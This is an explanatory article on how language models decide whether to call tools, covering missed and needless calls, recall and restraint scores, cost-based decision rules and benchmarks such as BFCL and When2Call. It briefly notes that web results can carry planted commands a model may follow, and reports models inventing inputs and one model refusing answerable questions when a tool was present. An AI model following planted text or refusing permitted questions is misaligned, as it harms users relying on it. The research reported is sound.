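# When a language model should call a tool: balancing missed calls against needless ones

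## What a model chooses between when it has tools

On its own, a large language model can only produce text. Its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up, is limited to its training data. It cannot check today's weather, read a customer's order record or send an email. Developers therefore give the model tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator, a database query or a function that issues refunds. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the program.

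A model with tools must decide at every step whether to use them. A missed call occurs when the model needs a tool but doesn't call it, and a needless call occurs when it calls a tool even though it needs none or none of the available tools fits the request. Training a model to call tools readily leaves few missed calls but many needless ones, and training it to avoid needless calls can increase missed calls again.

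### One request through the loop

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* works through a question about the weather in Paris. The developer has written a function, `get_weather`, that takes a location.

The model receives the user's question and a description of the tool, which gives its name, what it does, which inputs it takes and which of them it requires. OpenAI's software puts this description into the system message, the block of instructions before the conversation, and bills for it as input text. The model reads the description and the question together, writes a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location, and stops. The developer's code runs the function and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius. The code then sends the tool description, the question, the call and the result to the model as text, and the model tells the user that it is 25 degrees in Paris. The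 model could instead have written another call, and the code would have repeated the process.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a call, and separate software executes it. This is true even for some tools, such as web search, that the AI company runs on its own servers, where the developer sees only the result. Because the two steps are separate, the surrounding software can check or block a call before it runs.

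Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, write the loop down formally. A tool is a name *n*, a description *d*, a list of parameters *p* and an executable program *e*. Given a user's query *q*, the model draws its output *s* from a probability distribution:

P(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ))

That expression does not include the program *e*. The model receives only each tool's label, so a vague or exaggerated description can lead to a bad decision even when the program works perfectly. The formula also has no separate step for deciding whether to call a tool. A call is one of the sequences the model might produce, so anything that shifts the probabilities, such as training, the system message, or the wording of a description, can change how often the model calls. After a call, the system appends the result to the context, and the model draws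 its next output conditioned on that result.

### Call, answer, ask or decline

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a test of whether models call tools at the right times, sorts a model's possible responses into four types. For example, an online shop's assistant might have two tools, one that looks up an order by its number and one that issues a refund.

A customer writes, "Where is order 4471?" The answer is in the shop's database and could not have come from training, so the assistant should call the lookup tool. Another customer asks how to say "thank you for the parcel" in Spanish. The assistant can answer that from what it learned in training, and Anthropic lists translation, summarisation and general-knowledge questions among the tasks where a tool adds nothing.

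"Where is my order?" is harder. The right tool is available, but the customer hasn't given the order number it requires. The assistant should ask a clarifying question to get the number before it acts, but it may make up a number instead. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns developers that when a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude models may fill in "New York, NY". The larger Opus models are much more likely to ask than the Sonnet models. A call is invented if it uses input values the user never gave or a tool that nobody offered.

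If someone asks the shop's assistant whether it will rain tomorrow, it should say that it can't answer with the tools it has, since none is for weather. This mismatch is easy to spot, but Ross and colleagues give a subtler one, in which a model can search a database of student records and the user wants the students' grades.

A single conversation can include several of these, such as a question, then a call, then an answer. When to call also depends on the model, because a model needs a tool only for tasks it would fail without one. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured this by having seven models describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it. With hindsight, the best policy would have searched for 39% of them for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. So a list of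 requests marked "needs a tool" or "needs no tool" strictly applies to only one model, unless the answers are something no model could know without a tool, like the contents of the shop's database.

### Counting the two errors

The table below sorts requests into four groups by whether they needed a call and whether the model made one. The counts are for an imaginary model and 200 requests, half of which need a call. The lower row covers requests the model can answer itself, requests that no offered tool fits, and requests that still lack a required input.

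| | Model calls | Model does not call |
|---|---|---|
| Call needed (100 requests) | 90 needed calls | 10 missed calls |
| No call needed (100 requests) | 20 needless calls | 80 rightly left alone |

Recall is the share of cases needing a call in which the model makes one, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Restraint is the share of cases needing no call in which the model makes none, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's calls that were needed. The model made 90 needed calls and 20 needless ones, so its precision is 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

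Recall and restraint have to be judged together, because a model that always calls a tool has perfect recall and no restraint, and a model that never calls one has the reverse. Precision depends on the mix of requests. If 100 of 200 requests need a call, a model with 90% recall and 80% restraint makes 90 needed calls and 20 needless ones, so its precision is 82%. If only 20 of the 200 need a call, the same model makes 18 needed calls and 36 needless ones, and its precision drops to 33%. A precision figure from a test in which half the questions need tools is therefore a poor guide to the model's precision in a product whose users mostly chat.

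Published scores with these names do not always measure the same thing. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls its leaderboard the de facto standard for this kind of testing. The leaderboard has a "relevance" score and an "irrelevance" score. According to *LoopTool* (2025), a model earns relevance credit for a suitable call even if the input values are wrong, and irrelevance credit for making no call when the query has nothing to do with the tools. These scores are close to recall and restraint. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to use a calculator, is much stricter. It compares each call with a reference solution and counts a match only if the quantities, the operation and the position in the solution all agree. A model that rightly used the calculator but entered the wrong number would lose both precision and recall, so a low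 score there does not necessarily mean poor judgement about when to call.

The table's right-hand column groups answering, asking and declining together. If the shop's assistant made up a forecast for tomorrow, that answer would therefore go in the box for requests where it was right not to call a tool.

### Why both errors matter for safety

A missed call can leave the user with an invented or outdated answer that reads just like a correct one. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM-540B answer questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, and examined samples of 50 wrong answers by hand. Made-up facts or reasoning steps caused 56% of the sampled failures when the model reasoned without looking anything up, and none when it could consult Wikipedia. However, 23% of the sampled failures with Wikipedia followed a search that returned nothing useful, and overall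 accuracy was slightly lower with lookup (27.4%) than without it (29.4%).

Needless calls can look merely silly. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil-first language model, reports that an intermediate version called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. One of them was "hi", which prompted a harmless Wikipedia search.

A needless call can also make a good answer worse. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B described 150 of the 500 entities accurately without help. When it was made to search anyway, it did worse on 32% of those. Searching improved 44% of the 350 it had not described well, so the tool was still worth having. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) found in *SMART* that two small models sometimes used a tool on school mathematics problems and got wrong what they could have solved without one.

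Searching also carries a security risk. A search result is text that a stranger wrote, and it enters the same context as the user's instructions. If a web page contains a sentence phrased as a command, the model may follow it. A needless search adds this risk without any benefit.

All of this applies even to read-only calls, which fetch or compute something and change nothing outside the conversation. State-changing calls do things like issue a refund, delete a file or send a message, and a needless one can do damage that no later reply repairs. A needless call is a separate problem from an overeager action, in which a model pursuing the user's own goal does more than the user authorised, because an overeager action may well help with the task.

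### Three ways of training the choice

Supervised fine-tuning uses example requests paired with the responses the developers want, and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. Preference optimisation uses two responses to the same request, one better and one worse, and trains the model to favour the better one. The worse response can be one that makes a needless tool call.

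Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on what the score measures. An outcome-only reward checks the final answer and ignores how many calls the model made. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) identifies this kind of reward as one cause of needless calls.

### Where the question came from

The two best-known early systems already dealt with when to call a tool. One of them, *ReAct*, from October 2022, prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning, actions and the results of those actions. Yao and colleagues also tried having the model answer the same question many times from its own knowledge and search Wikipedia only if no answer appeared in at least half of the samples. This rule scored 64.6% on a fact-checking test, compared with 60.9% for always looking things up and 60.4%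 for never doing so.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a tool. They had a model insert possible calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and checked whether each one helped the model predict the words that followed. Write L⁺ for the prediction error when the model sees the call and its result, and L⁻ for the lower of two errors, one with no call and one with a call but no result. They kept a call only if L⁻ − L⁺ reached a set threshold, then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls included. The resulting model was somewhat selective. On a test of completing factual statements, it called a tool for 40.3% of the examples and tended not to call one when it could do without. To increase tool use, the researchers let the model start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most likely next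 tokens. Calls rose to 98.1% and accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, but the model was no longer selective. They also list as a limitation that the model doesn't take into account how much computation a call takes.

The large datasets that came next mostly taught models how to call tools. ToolBench, which *ToolLLM* (2023) introduced, covers more than 16,000 real programming interfaces. Its makers had a language model write instructions to suit those interfaces, producing over 126,000 instructions with worked solutions, according to *ToolGate* (2026). Data made this way rarely includes requests that are better handled without a tool. *MassTool* (2025) reports that existing datasets held only queries requiring tools, and adds 31,229 that require none.

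Researchers were also developing tests of when a model should not call a tool. MetaTool, from 2023, has 1,040 queries for checking whether a model recognises when to use a tool, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). In February 2024, *Look Before You Leap* (2024) reported that GPT-4, given six worked examples, correctly judged whether a query needed a tool 78.1% of the time. A far smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for this task reached 98.6%, though on their own kind of data. The Berkeley leaderboard was public by 13 March 2024, when Willison (2024) linked to it in a blog note, *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*. Its irrelevance category checked only whether the model made a call. A year later, *When2Call* began to score what the model did instead.

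## Weighing a missed call against a needless one

How many needless calls are worth accepting to avoid one missed call depends on how much harm each error does, which a test that only counts errors doesn't measure. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for such decisions, which is to assign a cost to each possible outcome and choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

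### The rule for one request

Suppose a model has a chance *p* of answering a request correctly unaided, and a chance *q* of answering it correctly with the tool. A wrong answer causes a loss *L*, and a call costs *c*. Answering unaided then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, while calling has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. Calling is cheaper when

(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c*

So the tool has to raise the chance of a right answer enough to justify the call. *ToolGate*, which covers calls to image-analysis tools, treats the difference *q* − *p* as the "value of information", a concept decision analysts have used since the 1960s.

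Suppose *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.05. If the loss from a wrong answer is 1, the tool must add more than 0.05 to the chance of being right, so the model should call it only when *p* is below 0.85. If the loss is 0.2, the tool must add more than 0.25, so *p* must be below 0.65. For example, an online shop's assistant might have a 75% chance of remembering the returns deadline correctly. It should look the deadline up if a wrong date would cost the customer a refund (*L* = 1), but it can answer from memory if the customer is merely curious (*L* = 0.2).

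The threshold is *q* − *c*/*L*, which gets closer to *q* as the stakes rise but never passes it. So it makes no sense to call a tool that lowers the chance of a right answer, however bad a wrong answer would be.

Some calls also do harm that has nothing to do with the answer. A search query can leak a private detail, and a call that changes a database can change the wrong record. Write *h* for the expected harm, meaning its probability times its size. The model should then call when

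(*q* − *p*)*L* > *c* + *h*

A 1% chance of a harm of size 10 gives *h* = 0.1, which lowers the threshold in the first example from 0.85 to 0.75. If the harm is of size 100, *h* is 1, and no gain in accuracy can justify the call. This handles accidents reasonably well but not permission, because a large enough gain would always outweigh *h*, and a user who forbids an action hasn't agreed to allow it in exchange for a better answer. The rule also compares only two options, and asking the user is a third with its own drawbacks.

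### Estimating the numbers

The cost *c* includes the tool provider's charge, the extra model usage that a call causes, and the user's wait. The tools in the benchmark behind *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) were free, but their results went back into the model's context as input text and led to further turns. That accounted for an estimated 4–12% of the cost of a run.

The chance *q* is easy to overestimate, because it depends on how well the model uses the tool. Even with a calculator that is always right, a model can enter the wrong sum or misread the result. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school mathematics problems, most of them padded with irrelevant sentences. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by writing out its reasoning and 76.6% with a calculator. The small model Qwen3-4B solved 85.4% by writing out its reasoning and 52.1%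 with a calculator. Both models also did worse with the calculator on the original problems, so the padding doesn't explain the loss.

To find the cause, they added a condition in which the model made calls but got back only a placeholder. Qwen3-4B lost 54.2 points when it made these empty calls and regained 21.4 when the calculator returned real results. They attribute the 54.2-point loss to the calling procedure itself. That probably overstates the procedure's effect, since a model that receives placeholders also has to deal with useless results, but the net loss of about 33 points doesn't depend on this explanation. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the three models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points by using tools.

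The measured value of search also depends on whether declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as a right answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. A developer who measures *q* only on answerable questions will therefore overvalue search.

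An average can also hide a lot of variation. *ToolGate* reports on 15,782 calls that a model made while answering questions about images. The researchers asked for the model's best answer immediately before and after each call. The answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%, and the other 78.3% of calls didn't change it. The average gain was about 0.019, which with *L* = 1 is too small to justify a call with a penalty of 0.05. Some of these calls may have helped at a later step, which this method can't detect. Even so, making every proposed call looks like a poor policy here, and most of the possible benefit would come from identifying the 11.8% of calls that corrected an answer.

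### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues break the decision into three parts. Tool need is whether the model would score below an acceptable level without the tool. Tool utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, so it can be negative. Affordability is whether that gain justifies the cost of the call. If there is only enough money for *K* calls, the best policy is to use them on the *K* requests with the largest positive gains.

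A model's need for a tool limits the tool's utility. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 0.9 unaided can gain at most 0.1 from any tool. In the rule above, *q* cannot exceed 1, so the gain cannot exceed 1 − *p*. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.05, a model with at least a 95% chance of being right unaided can skip the call, however good the tool is.

A model can need help badly and still get none from the tool. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the experiment, solved 17% of a set of multiplication problems unaided, but none when it had to use a calculator. Utility is also harder to predict than need, because it depends on what the tool will return and what the model will do with the result. The estimators that Wu and colleagues built from models' internal states predicted need more reliably than utility.

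Their experiment covered six open models (3 to 120 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three of the six tasks used web search: the 500 entity descriptions, 500 factual questions taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and 314 single-step questions cut from longer ones in the Berkeley leaderboard. The other three used a calculator: 1,319 word problems with large numbers, 1,000 multiplication chains, and 1,000 squares of numbers up to 40 digits long.

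Each model did every task without the tool, when required to use it, and when free to choose whether to use it. Comparing the first two runs shows how useful the tool was for each request. A product's ordinary logs don't allow this comparison, because they record each request either with a tool call or without one.

### Four policies on one task

The table below gives the results for the entity task, with the share of requests on which the model searched in brackets. GPT-4o split each description into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the score is the share of claims that were correct. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 descriptions and agreed with at least 92% of them. Wu and colleagues call this a limited check, because nearly all the labels were the same.

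| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
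| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

If calls carried no penalty, always searching would match or beat every model's own choice. Mistral never searched and lost 13 points as a result. Three other models searched nearly every time, so their choices barely differed from always searching.

Subtracting a penalty for each call changes the ranking. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.11 points by searching on the 30% of requests it picked, or about 0.37 per call. Searching on the remaining 70% added only 0.04, or about 0.06 per call. With a penalty of 0.05 points per call, letting the model choose and always searching score about the same. With a penalty of 0.10, letting the model choose scores higher, at 0.69 against 0.66 after the penalty.

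Always searching raised GPT-5.5's score by only 0.01, so never searching is the best of the three real policies once the penalty per call exceeds about 0.01. On the Berkeley questions, forced search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.38 to 0.76.

The gains and losses for GPT-OSS-120B described earlier come from sorting its scores into three bands: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9. Over all 500 descriptions, search moved 154 (31%) into a higher band and 56 (11%) into a lower one, and left 290 (58%) in the same band. The hindsight policy still searched on 61% of requests, because it searches whenever doing so raises the score, even slightly within a band. If each call carried a penalty, many of those searches would not be worth making.

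The description of "Sky Blue" was one that got worse. Without search, the model described the colour, and every claim was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With those results in its context, the model described the club and another team, and the description scored 0.58.

### Why the hindsight score is an upper bound

The hindsight policy keeps the better of two finished answers, whereas a real policy has to choose before either answer exists. Even a model that could judge its own knowledge perfectly couldn't predict that a search for "Sky Blue" would bring up football. The gap between 0.72 and 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B therefore doesn't measure how much the model could gain from better judgement.

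Chance widens the gap further. When outputs vary from run to run, one of two answers will often be better by luck, and a score computed in hindsight includes that luck. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) analyses the same problem in systems that choose between models. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly. At least one will be right about 65% of the time, so choosing in hindsight scores about 65%, while any policy that must commit to one model beforehand scores 10%.

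Averaging repeated runs reduces this effect but does not remove it. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the best model for each question from ten or fewer runs overstated the achievable accuracy by up to 8.7%.

In the entity task, this matters most for GPT-5.5. The open models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely output each time. GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where its answers vary, because OpenAI doesn't offer temperature 0 for it. Some of its rise from 0.85 to 0.94 with hindsight is probably luck.

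### Telling the model the price

Knowing the costs does not ensure that a model will apply the rule. Wu and colleagues gave models a budget of $10,000 and a price per search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. When the prompt left them to work out how many searches they could still afford, all of them failed to stay within the budget.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, used the same numbers as the first worked example: a penalty of 0.05 per call and a value of 1 for a correct answer. Their models answered questions with a search tool that the researchers could break so that it returned irrelevant paragraphs. Each model could take at most eight actions, including the final answer.

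A run of useless results is evidence that the next search will fail too, so *q* should fall with each one. The models whose judgements the researchers recorded labelled a broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. With no price mentioned, most kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 15–17% of the time when made to answer at once, and at most 7% of the time when allowed to continue. Under the rule, another search was therefore a mistake even if it cost nothing.

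Stating the penalties did not fix this. The 7–8 billion parameter models still tended to answer only when they reached the limit, and they did no better than when given only the limit. Qwen3-32B partly took the useless results into account. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead answered almost every question whether or not its searches had been useful, which worked rather well in this test but did not follow the rule. A developer can't count on getting a particular balance by writing the penalties into the prompt.

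### Choosing between two models

Many developers never see *p* and *q* for individual requests. They choose between models, or between versions of one model, with known error rates. Suppose two models know the same facts and differ only in how readily they call tools. Model A has 95% recall and 70% restraint, while Model B has 85% recall and 95% restraint. Each handles 1,000 requests, of which 200 need a tool.

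Model A misses 10 needed calls and makes 240 needless ones, while model B misses 30 and makes 40. Choosing A over B therefore avoids 20 missed calls but adds 200 needless ones, so the two models tie when a missed call does ten times as much harm as a needless one. A is better if the ratio is higher, and B is better if it is lower.

Now suppose that 800 of the 1,000 requests need a tool. A misses 40 calls and makes 60 needless ones, while B misses 120 and makes 10. Choosing A avoids 80 missed calls and adds 50 needless ones. The two models tie if a missed call is 50/80, or 0.625, times as bad as a needless one, so A is better even if a missed call is somewhat less bad. The result changes, although the models don't, because A has fewer chances to make a needless call and B has more chances to miss a needed one.

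Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the general formula for comparing classifiers in this way. Write *s* for the share of requests that need a tool, *M* for the cost of a missed call and *N* for the cost of a needless one. The expected cost per request is

*s*(1 − recall)*M* + (1 − *s*)(1 − restraint)*N*

Setting the costs of A and B equal gives a tie at

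*M*/*N* = (0.25/0.10) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

where 0.25 is the gap between the models in restraint and 0.10 is the gap in recall. If half of all requests need a tool, the tie is at 2.5. If only 5% do, it is at 47.5.

We can calculate *M* and *N* from the rule for one request. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.9 on requests that need the tool, and that each call carries a penalty of 0.05. With *L* = 1, a missed call forgoes a gain of 0.70 but avoids the 0.05 penalty, so *M* is 0.65. If the tool makes no difference on the other requests, *N* is the 0.05 penalty. The ratio *M*/*N* is then 13, and A is better when 200 of the 1,000 requests need a tool. With *L* = 0.2, *M* falls to 0.09 and the ratio to 1.8, so B is better.

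Small harms from needless calls can change the result. If *L* is again 1 and each needless call also lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.05, *N* doubles to 0.10, the ratio drops from 13 to 6.5, and B becomes the better choice. Losses like those in the calculator and image experiments can therefore reverse a decision that looks clear when a needless call costs only money.

Always calling and never calling are also options, and they sometimes beat both models. The table shows which of the four has the lowest expected loss for each range of *M*/*N*.

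| Best policy | 200 of 1,000 need a tool | 800 of 1,000 need a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | below 0.24 | below 0.015 |
| Model B | 0.24 to 10 | 0.015 to 0.625 |
| Model A | 10 to 56 | 0.625 to 3.5 |
| Always call | above 56 | above 3.5 |

At a ratio of 5, for instance, B is the best choice in the first column, but calling every time is best in the second. The best balance between recall and restraint depends on the deployment, and averaging the two scores on a leaderboard implicitly fixes one ratio and mix.

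A developer can still rule out some models without knowing how much each kind of error matters. Suppose model C has 88% recall and 80% restraint, which gives it better recall than B and better restraint than A. Sending 60% of requests at random to A and the rest to B would give the same 80% restraint with 91% recall, so C is never the best option. Provost and Fawcett generalise this test by plotting every classifier's two error rates on a graph and keeping only the classifiers on the outer edge.

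The share *s* is harder to find than it looks, because logs record how often a model called a tool and not how often it needed one. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 171,264 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated, and counts the turns that involved a web search. If A and B handled the same 1,000 requests, with 200 needing a tool, such a count would show 430 calls for A and 210 for B. A developer who knows a model's recall and restraint can correct for this:

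*s* = (call rate − (1 − restraint)) / (recall − (1 − restraint))

For A, that is (0.43 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 0.2.

A single ratio for a whole product is a simplification too, since the same assistant may get a question about a drug dose and then one about a film. Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities first and then applying the costs to them. For tool calls, this would mean estimating *p* and *q* for each request and letting the developer set *L* and *c*. The developer could then use the same model in a clinic and in a quiz app and change only *L* and *c*.

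## Testing whether a model calls, asks, declines or answers

The comparison of models A and B assumed that their recall and restraint were known, but in practice someone has to measure them. The test must include both requests that need a call and requests that don't, or a model could pass by always calling or never calling.

Not calling a tool also covers three different responses: asking the user for a missing input, declining, and answering from parametric knowledge. Suppose a test has 400 requests, with 100 for which the right response is to call a tool and 100 for each of the other three. A model that always calls scores 25%, and so does a model that always declines. Distinguishing them requires a separate score for each type of request, and none of the main tests described below reports all four.

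### Irrelevance detection in the Berkeley leaderboard

In the irrelevance category of the Berkeley leaderboard, the model has one or more functions available, but none suits the request. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reprints an item in which the user requests the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function calculates body mass index from weight and height.

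A model passes if it makes no call. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), it may explain that no function applies or simply reply in text. The replies "25 square metres", "40 square metres" and "I can't calculate that" therefore all pass.

In April 2026, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reported average irrelevance scores of 80.2% for leading models and 62.5% for open-source ones, so leading models called an unsuitable function on about one item in five and open-source models on more than one in three. The paper suggests that models call tools to make up for gaps in their reasoning. This may be true, but the test records only whether a model made a call.

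Some newer scores are higher. In October 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych measured Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at 88.8% on the items that the benchmark's makers wrote and 81.1% on those that users contributed (*Small agents should know what their tools do*). Three fine-tuned models in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) made 17, 11 and 6 errors on the 240 items by the benchmark's makers, or 93% to 97.5% correct. Every error was a call to a function that overlapped with the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when a user asked about traffic laws in Texas. Almost the only items that models at this level still get wrong are near misses, and the category has few of those.

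A model can also score well because it hardly ever calls anything. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B scored 0.0% on single requests that needed a call and 99.9% on irrelevance. The overall score is a plain average of four categories, so Minerva gets 25.0%, ahead of FastwebMIIA-7B at 24.5%, even though FastwebMIIA-7B got some calls right.

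Kovalenko and Redchych accidentally produced a milder case when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on public data that contained many stock refusals. The model's irrelevance score rose from 88.8% to 95.8%, but its accuracy on the calling tasks written by the benchmark's makers fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

The format of the calls also affects the score. GPT-5 nano scored 88.5% on irrelevance when it used OpenAI's built-in calling format and 45.4% when the tool descriptions and calls were ordinary text in the prompt. A score from one format may therefore be badly wrong for a product that uses the other.

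The leaderboard's relevance category is much smaller than its irrelevance category. EvalScope's *bfcl v4* lists 16 relevance items and 1,124 irrelevance items, so each relevance item is worth 6.25 percentage points of the relevance score. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports the effect of training a Granite model on different slices of data. In four of the eight trained versions, relevance rose from 81.25% to 87.5%, while irrelevance fell from 76% to between 66% and 69%. The rise in relevance is one extra item in each version, which is too little to show that training traded restraint for recall.

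The leaderboard's ordinary calling tasks are a better source for recall because there are well over a thousand of them. But published accuracy on them also drops when a model chooses the wrong function or input, so an evaluator who wants recall has to go back to the outputs and count how often the model made any call.

### Three items from one request

*When2Call* has harder mismatches, and it scores what the model does instead of calling a tool. Ross and colleagues started with the leaderboard's user-contributed requests and used the language model Mixtral 8x22B to sort them by what an answer would require. They dropped requests that a model could answer from public knowledge or with a calculator, then turned each remaining request into up to three test items.

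For a forecast tool that requires a city and a date, the first item might be the unchanged request "Will it rain in Leeds on Friday?", and the model should call the tool. For the second item, Mixtral rewrites the request without one required input ("Will it rain on Friday?"), and the model should ask for the city. For the third, Mixtral is given the tool's description and writes a related request that the tool can't serve, such as one about air quality in Leeds. The model should say that it can't answer.

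The second kind of item exists only for tools with at least two required inputs, since removing the only input would leave an almost empty question. The test has 1,295 items where the model should call a tool, 1,062 where it should ask a clarifying question and 1,295 where it should decline. On 258 of the 3,652 items the model gets no tools at all, so any call it makes is invented.

The published scores are for models from 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Fifteen existing open models chose the right response on 43% to 54% of items, compared with the 35% that always calling a tool would have scored. Larger models were not reliably better, and the smallest Qwen 2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) beat the 72-billion-parameter one. The open models still chose to call a tool in 9% to 67% of cases when they had none.

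OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 26% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo in 22% and GPT-4o mini in 41%. Ross and colleagues tested these three models on a subset of 300 items, and their statistics list only 18 that offered no tool. No whole number out of 18 gives 26%, so the actual number of such items must have been different, and the three rates are best read as rough.

The results for two of the open models show why a single figure for restraint isn't enough. The table shows how often each model chose a tool call and how often it chose the right response.

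| Right response | Llama 3.1 70B: called | Llama 3.1 70B: right | Qwen 2.5 72B: called | Qwen 2.5 72B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the tool | 99.6% | 99.6% | 86% | 86% |
| Ask for the missing input | 95% | 4% | 34% | 64% |
| Decline | 80% | 4% | 37% | 4% |

Llama called a tool almost regardless of the request. Qwen was much better at not calling, refraining on 64% of the items that needed no call, but it chose the right response on only 31% of those items. On the items it should have declined, it most often asked the user a question, although no answer would have made the tool fit. In another 162 cases it chose the made-up answer.

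The two benchmarks can also rank models in opposite orders. Among the 15 open models, xLAM 7B had the highest irrelevance score on the Berkeley leaderboard (79.8%) and the lowest accuracy on *When2Call* (42.7%). GPT-4-Turbo scored 35.6% on irrelevance but 64.3% on *When2Call*, the best of the three OpenAI models.

### Scoring by probability or by a judge

Ross and colleagues scored the open models on prepared responses rather than generated text. Each item has four such responses, one each for calling, asking, declining and answering directly. The test computes the log-probability that the model assigns to each, adjusts for length, and takes the highest as the model's choice. This takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and is unaffected by the order of the options. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which rules out many closed models, and the results depend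 on how the prepared responses are worded.

For closed models, *When2Call* used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge to sort each model's written response into one of the four types. It compared the judge with the probability method using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged over the response types. For two models with ordinary tool training, the methods roughly agreed (29.7 and 27.9 for one, 31.9 and 34.8 for the other). *When2Call* also trained a model on its own data, and for that model the probability method gave 52.4 and the judge 66.1. The paper suggests that such a model comes to favor the phrasings it saw in training, so it gives less probability to the test's wording even when it would respond correctly.

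The judge method is therefore safer for a model trained on this kind of task. The OpenAI scores can't be compared directly with the open models' scores, because both the method and the number of items differ. GPT-4-Turbo was both the judge and the highest scorer, but as judge it only identified the type of each response and did not decide which type was right.

Some of the test items are also faulty. Ross and colleagues checked 50 requests that the model should decline and found problems with nine, including three that a model could partly answer without a tool. One inherited request asks for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. A reply that the trees will grow moderately is vague but not clearly made up.

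A more basic limit is that *When2Call* always counts a direct answer as wrong. That suits requests for live or private data, but it leaves out questions that a model can answer itself when no tool fits. A model that declines whenever it has no suitable tool therefore gets full marks on a third of the test, but would wrongly decline to answer the user who asked about the triangle.

### When the model could have answered

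Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, built a test on the opposite assumption. They wrote 500 pairs of questions across ten subjects and gave each subject one tool. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as a question about the current weather in Paris. The other is on the same subject, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, but the tool can't answer it and the model should already know the answer.

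Each model answered the second question without any tool, then answered it again in the same wording with the tool available, so the tool was the only difference. Six models answered 98.2% of the questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it.

Most of this loss didn't come from needless calls. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in just 7.8% of trials, yet its score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. In one case it correctly named the anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. A test that checked only for calls would have given Flash-Lite a restraint score of 92%.

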